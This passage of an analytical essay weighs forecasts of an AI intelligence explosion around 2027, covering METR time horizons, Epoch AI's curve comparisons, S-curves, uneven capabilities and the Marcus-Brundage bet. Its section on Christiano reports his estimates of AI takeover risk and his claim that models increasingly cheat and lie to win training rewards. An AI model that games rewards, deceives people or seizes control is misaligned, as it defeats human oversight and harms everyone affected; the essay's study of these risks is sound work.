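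SAR could therefore arrive in 2027 without runaway feedback, but TED-AI would very nearly require it to arrive the same year, since little time would be left after SAR. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance, and TED-AI cannot come first. These figures imply that if SAR arrives in 2027, there is a 71% chance (50/70) that TED-AI will follow before the year ends. Simple trend lines provide little information about the interval between the two, so the estimate has to rely more on the full model and on judgement.

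### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano reached a similar view of the timing. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made ChatGPT usable, and led safety work at the US government's AI centre. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but spoke for himself in three public lectures in Toronto in November. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and meaningful risk within 6 to 12 months, though much of the risk lies further out. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as saying "six to 18 months" in the second lecture, so the window is approximate.

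He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and controlling what happens on Earth, so that a person who wanted to stop them would have as little chance as one citizen against the US military. He expects conflict because training rewards high scores, and models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. He would put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He stresses that such numbers are subjective and not based on a model or a record of similar events.

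Paul Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, according to his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, published on 16 November. He described the risk of losing control of AI during that year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He would put it well above 10% if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them significantly.

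Christiano's 1 in 3 odds are for superintelligence, which would be a singularity in Chalmers's core sense if successive generations of AI had built it. A takeover also requires AI to act against people and succeed. Someone could accept Christiano's odds but reject his fears because they expect companies to learn to control such systems. A takeover could also happen without an intelligence explosion if less capable systems are good enough at hacking and persuasion.

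Christiano changed his mind about the timing because of METR's report and AI's performance in mathematics and computer science, where he thinks the advances of October alone surpassed those of the previous decade. He asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. The comparison shows how suddenly AI can move ahead in a research field, but proofs are easy to check, while testing an idea for training a better model may take a large experiment. Christiano accepts that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but he replies that AI companies are also putting far more money and effort into automating it.

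His short-term fears are early even among people who worry about AI takeover. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes expecting a takeover by May 2027 as an outlier view, and reports that most of the AI safety community thinks such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

### The assumption that nobody slows down

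The AI Futures Project and Christiano both say what they expect if development continues at full speed, so the probability that SAR will actually arrive in 2027 also depends on how likely a slowdown is. A forecaster who gives SAR a 60% chance at full speed, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule it out, should give it a 45% chance overall (0.6 × 0.75). The forecasters hope for a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think no company is ready to make a SAR safe. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, and American companies would no longer dare to slow down.

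The heads of leading AI companies have also proposed limits. Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to "pace" the frontier, which means limiting how fast the most capable models advance. His later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, lists five things AI legislation should contain and describes steps Anthropic has already taken alone, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. In late November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing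 among eight equally likely ones. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI published figures for its own models and asked other companies to do the same. Publishing figures does not slow development, so the forecasts will stand until companies or governments adopt actual limits.

### How independent and how stable the dates are

Most of the methods point to 2027, but they draw on much the same evidence. The research taste method and the filtered model rely on METR's estimate for Anthropic. The automation graph comes from Anthropic. The August extrapolation of coding uplift drew heavily on surveys of Anthropic's staff, and two of the November methods use the same kind of self-report. If Anthropic is unusual, or if its recent gains have a cause METR missed, nearly all the dates would be wrong in the same direction. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of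 the evidence METR found most informative. TasteVal and the mathematical proofs are more independent, but neither measures how fast a company's models improve.

The dates are also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. With Kokotajlo's August figures, the formula for coding uplift gives May 2028. If uplift was already 4, the average in an April survey of Anthropic staff, the formula gives September 2027. If it was only 1.3, the formula gives February 2029. The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters as much. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the effect, its own contribution is between 1.2 and 2.4. At 1.2, AI's speedup in November would be no greater than the group's figure for May, and there would be little reason to move any forecast.

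The group's assessment can change quickly. In August it judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in its AI 2027 scenario. In November it put AI's contribution to the pace of progress five months ahead of that scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one METR's report implied. Filtering the simulations keeps only the few runs with an acceleration that large, which is reasonable if the model has the right structure and only its parameters were off. If the model leaves out whatever caused the surprise, the remaining runs match November for the wrong reasons and may predict what comes next badly. The group looked for explanations of the model's failure and reached no firm conclusion.

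Zvi Mowshowitz accepts most of the argument but puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He notes that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift the predicted dates dramatically, and he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one possibility. He thinks much of the November alarm came from people catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Still, without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. In *AI #194*, he advises readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a 2029 in which life looks mostly normal.

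### What sceptics replied

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but on 22 November he argued that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. His most important objection concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, not whether automated researchers could produce an AI that outperforms experts in law or medicine, where useful data may be slow to collect. Someone who already doubted that step has no reason to change their mind because of METR's report. The objection seems right, and it weakens the forecast for TED-AI much more than the one for SAR.

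He also questions how much of the acceleration AI caused. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR did not rule out that the increase explains part of the speed-up. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model predicts that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even with no increase in AI's help. Tadepalli also thinks AI's help is modest. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the newest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. He calculates that this corresponds to a labour uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

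Tadepalli has shown that AI's share could be much smaller than 80%, but his figures do not explain a good part of the acceleration that METR found. Multiplying 1.24 by 1.12 gives about 1.4, which is near the bottom of METR's range and well short of a doubling. Tadepalli expects Anthropic's true uplift to be higher than the OpenAI figure. OpenAI's question also compared new models with an older one, so it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

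In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts with records of how AI performs inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, models complete research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates derived from ECI scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. This gap seriously undermines charts that present benchmark results as a guide to real work. It weakens the November forecast less, since the AI Futures Project already preferred uplift to time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon full automation would require. But an AI that fails one in five 16-minute tasks is still far from replacing a company's researchers, unless it can find and fix its own mistakes.

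*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil, shows that much of the disagreement is about degree. Kokotajlo puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. Erdil puts it at around 20%, though Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They differ more about 2027, when Kokotajlo expects superintelligence and Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

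## The case for steady exponential growth, and whether the trend lines are straight

Runaway progress would require AI's growth rate to rise. The simplest rival forecast is that AI's abilities will grow in 2027 by about the same percentage as in each of the last few years. People who expect this can point to quantities that have long grown at a nearly constant rate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale to the training compute of 47 leading models released between 2010 and 2024. Compute doubled every 5.3 months, give or take about a week, and the line accounts for 98% of the variation, even though developers changed their chips and model designs several times.

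The trend has held for so long that anyone who expects a break in 2027 has to explain why it would come then. One explanation is that AI will automate research. But AI was already helping researchers write code in 2025, and the measured trend includes any speed-up from that.

Steady growth would still be very fast. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd wrote in spring 2026 that if the trends merely continued, they would probably lead to something like AGI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years, compared with one to two years if progress accelerated. Someone can therefore expect a singularity around 2029 or 2030 without forecasting a break from the trend in 2027.

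### How METR measures a time horizon

Both camps rely heavily on METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average in which one very slow person counts for less than usual. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and staff check suspicious ones for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

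p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability that the agent completes a task of length t, h is its time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. An agent with a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 1 would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%, and it is often much shorter than the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about one hour.

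A "time horizon" describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could share them. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is also an average over very different results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

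### From seven months to about four

METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the horizons of several models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025 on the successor to the original tasks.

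In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and estimated the horizons again. The doubling time depends on both the task set and the starting date.

| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

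The 196 days are about six and a half months, though METR quotes seven. The 131 days are about 4.3 months, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. The AI Futures Project switched to the new figures in the spring. In its April update, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months, down from 5.5.

Part of the change since 2023 comes from METR's new set of tasks. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower on it than on the old set, and GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better but concedes that their mix of difficulty is probably slightly different.

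The human timings are a smaller problem for the trend. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that only one or two people had completed. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, in which case the long tasks would look shorter than they are and true growth would be faster than measured.

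By early 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models well. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model usually fails and tasks it usually completes. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on just 5 of those, and the longest takes about 30 hours. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR stressed how noisy such estimates are. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

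METR's new measurements, published on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), use tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and some are open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), growth remained exponential where a program can check the result, but models were weaker where the work calls for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models still improved on such tasks within a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends in hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish, so the evidence for a straight trend line is strongest for tasks that a program can check, which are also the easiest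 for developers to train on.

### What one more year on the line would bring

If the horizon doubles every T months, a year multiplies it by 2^(12/T). The table applies this formula to a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. According to Naam, Todd used Anthropic's capability index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest public models, and the table uses the top of that range. The table's shortest doubling time, 3.5 months, comes from Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, which gives it as the rate since reasoning models arrived.

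| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 131 hours | About 3 |
| 4.3 months | 6.9-fold | 277 hours | About 7 |
| 3.5 months | 10.8-fold | 431 hours | About 11 |

The slowest and fastest rates differ considerably, but even at the fastest, AI would not be able to handle projects that take a person a year by the end of the twelve months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times the starting horizon, so reaching that length in twelve months would take a doubling every 2.1 months.

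At the middle rate, an agent at the end of 2027 would have an even chance of completing a self-contained programming project that takes a skilled newcomer seven weeks. That could change how companies write software, because a failed attempt does little harm when a program can detect it. The agent would be less useful for work that has to succeed the first time. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 4 hours in early 2026, and a year of growth at the middle rate would raise that to about 28 hours, well under one working week.

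A seven-week horizon also would not allow a company to replace seven weeks of an experienced employee's work. METR's human testers start without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer, and most real jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR has also found that AI performance drops substantially when graders judge the whole result.

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the method to other fields, such as self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In a field where AI manages only five-minute tasks, a sevenfold increase would bring it to 35-minute tasks.

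Time horizons also leave out cost. In spring 2026 Todd estimated that a one-hour programming task cost about 30 cents with Anthropic's coding agent, compared with about $30 for a person. The price of computing power, which used to fall by around 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months.

Research can be expensive even at a low price per task, because researchers use agents so heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of coding agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% from September.

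### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

METR's estimated doubling time is shorter when the trend is measured from a later starting date. A curve that bends steadily upward would produce that pattern, and so would two straight lines that meet in 2024, with the second steeper than the first. If the curve is bending steadily, the doubling time should be shorter still by 2027, but if the slope changed only once, in 2024, it need not change again.

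Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether the trend lines are straight on four measures. These were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a measure Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. On all four scales, a straight line corresponds to exponential growth in some quantity, such as task length or the ratio of success to failure. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, with y as the score and t as time in years.

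| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | The same gain every year |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump and a new slope when reasoning models arrive |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a date chosen by the fit | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gentle acceleration |
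| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A yearly gain that rises by a fixed amount |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration whose strength depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A yearly gain that rises by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at the date t₀ |

A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data it had not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, compared the curve's predictions with later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cutoff date. Epoch AI's overall conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, such as counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases.

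Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index. Across those three, fitting separate trend lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

This result favours steady growth, because two straight lines predicted better than any continuously bending curve, including the hyperbolic one. But that advantage comes partly from hindsight. The split model uses information about which models are reasoning models, and someone forecasting in early 2024 could not have known that this distinction would matter. The test also cannot forecast the next invention of that kind. Epoch AI adds that "reasoning" covers several changes made within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power used for each answer, so the data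 cannot show which of them caused the faster trend.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not concentrated on training models for its conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. If so, part of the speed-up on the other measures reflects what companies chose to train for. Alternatively, an acceleration may have gone undetected because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the results into task lengths and also finds that a single curve fits well from June 2023 to February 2026, but language models estimated those lengths and no people were timed.

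Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate, because several accelerating curves predicted each measure nearly as well as the best one. Such curves lie close together at first, as exponential and hyperbolic curves do. Reasoning models had existed for only about a year and a half when Epoch AI ran its test, and just a few of them had set records.

Epoch AI tested how robust its rankings of the curves were by removing single observations or short blocks of data. Any curve that then beat the leader in at least 5% of the trials still counted as plausible. The comparison therefore gives good evidence that progress sped up after reasoning models arrived, but much weaker evidence about whether it has kept speeding up since.

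### What later measurements add

Measurements since April mostly continue the faster trend. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so this is weak evidence of further acceleration.

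The ECI is also a rough check on METR's trend. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the ECI rises 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, which matches METR's rate since 2023. At 16.4 points a year, it would double every 3.7 months. The rule of thumb comes from the same models that METR tested, which weakens the match as evidence.

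*Think Fast* (2026) fits curves to the horizons of models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. An exponential accounts for 87% of the variation and a hyperbola for 82%, compared with 46% for a straight line on an ordinary scale. The hyperbola fits only slightly worse than the exponential, but the date at which it reaches infinity moved a great deal when *Think Fast* resampled the data, so it is a poor basis for naming a year. Doubling times differed by subject, from 246 days in mathematics and science to 387 days in language and reasoning. They are much longer than METR's recent figures, so METR's faster trend may depend partly on letting models think at length.

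The spring of 2026 shows how hard it is to recognise a bend in the trend as it happens. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after its predecessor, and Claude Mythos Preview followed about two months later. Mythos seemed to represent six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own index, but outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's version. Todd wrote that an 80% horizon of about 6 hours would confirm the acceleration. METR's chart later showed 4 hours, which was below Todd's threshold but about four times the figure for Opus 4.6. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, that improvement would take over eight months.

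Todd thought the most plausible explanations were that the result was a fluke or that Mythos used an unusually large amount of training compute, which would bring later progress forward without raising the long-run rate. Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model and supports the compute explanation. Todd also suggested that agents might have learned general skills that help with tasks of every length, or that AI might already have made Anthropic's researchers much faster.

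More evidence has since come from Anthropic. Naam reports, for example, that METR found the company's internal index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Acceleration at one company does not necessarily mean the whole industry is accelerating, particularly if that company started behind its rivals.

The combined revenue of several companies can grow at an increasing rate even if each company's growth rate stays the same. According to Todd, the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This acceleration could reflect Anthropic's growing share of the total, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue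 grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. A chart of the best AI models can bend for the same reason when a fast-improving developer overtakes a slower one.

Time horizons could also accelerate without AI helping with research. Todd reports a common argument that an agent that can plan and correct its errors well enough to finish a task of several weeks should also manage one of several months. If so, each doubling would need less new skill than the last. One reader of Todd's article replied that junior programmers who can build a large feature in a few weeks do not necessarily know how to lead a million-line project over several years. The reply seems right about people, but nobody has tested AI on enough very long tasks to tell whether it also holds for AI.

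### When an exponential might be the start of an S-curve

Growth can also slow down. Many technologies follow an S-curve, growing almost exponentially early on and then levelling off at a ceiling. The table compares a quantity that keeps doubling with two S-curves that start at the same level and grow at almost the same rate at first.

| Doubling periods | Exponential | S-curve with ceiling 1,000 | S-curve with ceiling 100 |
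|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After four periods, the S-curve with the higher ceiling is less than 2% below the exponential, which is far too little to notice in data as noisy as METR's. The two S-curves are still close together, even though their ceilings differ by a factor of ten. METR says it doesn't use an S-curve because, without any sign of slowing, small errors in the data can produce very different ceilings.

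In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth in AI capabilities had already begun to slow. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and put its inflection point, after which absolute gains shrink, at 6 June 2025. Their curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. They chose their curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, so the few longest horizons counted most. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a doubling from 4 minutes to 8 the same weight as one from 4 hours to 8. Newer models have also exceeded the S-curve's forecast. An S-curve of this kind is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. In METR's original estimates, the leading models around June 2025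 had horizons of roughly two hours, which implies a ceiling of about four. Opus 4.5 passed that in November 2025, and even the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours.

Ge and colleagues make a better argument for why growth has looked exponential. They treat capability as the product of separate technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve. When one levels off, another can take over, as reasoning did after gains from larger models began to slow. In a simplified version with a fixed list of technologies, the percentage growth rate falls as each technology matures, and it approaches zero after the last one does. Continued exponential growth then depends on new breakthroughs.

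Their more detailed model puts the inflection point for the underlying models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. METR's November results show no slowdown on tasks that a program can check, though five months is a short time to detect one. The argument supports some caution about extending the line for many years, but it is weaker for a single year because it gives no reason to expect the current sources of growth to run out specifically in 2027.

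### Why the scale matters

Even a straight line can be misleading, because its meaning depends on the scale. On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much height as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) checked whether the two steps are equally hard. They used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate each task's difficulty for AI, and they let difficulty rise with task length in whatever pattern fitted best.

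Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model's horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little real improvement, while the next tenfold increase required much more. The new curve also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach, with the largest gains for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

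Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities directly and stretched the scale to match METR's, the two charts were almost identical. The line seems to describe steady progress in ability on these tasks, but converting ability into hours is less reliable. They see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same pattern. The horizon could rise sharply without a breakthrough if month-long tasks are hardly more difficult than week-long ones, or stall while models keep improving if they are much more difficult.

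An agent's usefulness need not grow steadily as its time horizon doubles. If a company needs an agent to complete 40-hour projects, METR's curve with β = 1 implies that as the agent's horizon doubles from 10 hours to 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, its success rate rises from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%. The largest gains come in the middle, and each later doubling adds less. But if the company can stop checking every result once the success rate reaches 80%, the doubling from 80 hours to 160 could save it more labour than all the earlier ones together.

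On real research tasks, how fast the horizon appears to grow depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In March 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 13% of those that would take four to eight. By October the figures were 46% and 35%, according to OpenAI. Agents thus did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the horizon at that low success rate had at least roughly doubled in seven months. But Naam finds that at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Researchers may have given the agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

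## The case that progress will stay uneven

Time horizons and capability indices average over many tasks, so they can rise steadily while some abilities barely improve. People who expect uneven progress think these slow abilities rule out a sudden break. They argue that intelligence consists of many different abilities, that these improve at different rates, and that a singularity in Good's sense needs nearly all of them. If so, AI would overtake people at one ability after another over many years.

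Few people in the debate reject the first two premises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. OpenAI's Greg Brockman agrees, although he thinks the company is 70% to 80% of the way to AGI. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he expects an AGI that is "still going to be jagged" but whose weakest skills are good enough for almost any intellectual task on a computer. An AI with uneven abilities could still be ultraintelligent in Good's sense if, for example, it were slightly better than the best lawyers and vastly better than the best mathematicians.

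The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which holds for Good's machine but not for his intelligence explosion. The explosion needs only skill at designing machines. The argument also assumes that strong abilities will not speed up progress in weak ones. Suppose that at present rates AI will surpass the best people at AI research in one year, at law in two and at screenwriting in four. If those rates hold, the three events are spread over three years. But if automated researchers make everything else improve five times as fast, the remaining three years of progress would take about seven months and look like a sudden break, even though the abilities were uneven all along.

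Marcus wrote in August 2026 that intelligence is multidimensional and that AI may have made a lot of progress on some dimensions and not so much on others. He uses "singularity" in Good's sense, a step beyond an AI that can do anything an expert can, so he relies on the third premise. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus add that people who think AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

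### Marcus's ten tasks

Marcus counted at most two of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage as within AI's reach, but he did not say which. They announced the bet on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. A panel of judges will decide, and each task may use roughly $1 million in computing power and ten weeks of one person's work. Systems may be adapted to a task, but ten entirely separate systems would not count. The bet excludes physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

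| Task | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Plausible, but reliability is uncertain |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Plausible, but reliability is uncertain |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in The New York Times, with no invented facts | Uncertain |
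| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Good evidence for turn-based puzzle games, doubtful for real-time games |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Uncertain |
| 6. Reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language | Length achieved, absence of bugs not shown |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-level books with little or no human help | Very probably not met |
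| 8. Write Oscar-level screenplays with little or no human help | Very probably not met |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-level discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable |
| 10. Translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Very probably met |

The case is clearest for task 10. A team of 1,000 agents running Claude Fable 5.2 translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, in 30 hours, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). An earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days. The bet requires 20 successes on 20 papers from different fields, and success on one theorem doesn't demonstrate that breadth. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came in Lean, at 17 million lines, so length is no longer an obstacle.

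For task 9, AI's independence is more in doubt than its discoveries. In the letter announcing the Riemann proof, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end and supplied dozens of steps that left him in awe. An expert choosing the approach is more than "little or no human involvement", but other results may fit that condition better. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. People could hardly have guided so many proofs closely. The judges would still have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and whether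 any of these results shifts a paradigm. The Riemann proof is so long and rough that mathematicians cannot yet tell how many new ideas it contains.

AI has improved very quickly at the kind of game described in task 4. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also does extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. But these games wait for the player's next move, and "almost any new video game" includes many that do not.

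For task 6, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build an operating system from an empty folder. More than 1,000 of its agents wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days, and the result starts up on a laptop and has windows, drivers and an installer. It is a prototype, though, and it could do all this and still contain many bugs.

Producing films, novels, obituaries and legal briefs mainly tests a model's reliability. If each obituary makes 40 factual claims and a model gets each claim right 99% of the time, only 67% of its obituaries will be free of errors. At 99.9% accuracy, 96% will be. A program can catch invented cases in a legal brief by looking each one up, but no program can tell whether the brief is persuasive.

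AI is furthest from succeeding at the creative tasks. *Hurtling through 2026* describes a milder test, in which AI must turn a one-paragraph prompt into a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired existing one. AI had not met it, even according to OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #190* in October that AI writing "still needs work".

In December, a strict judge could still count only two tasks as completed, while a lenient one might count six or seven. If AI fails at books and screenplays, it must complete all eight of the other tasks for Brundage to win, so Marcus has a good chance. But AI has advanced most since August on the mathematics and programming tasks, which are the closest to AI research.

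### The experiment behind the "jagged frontier"

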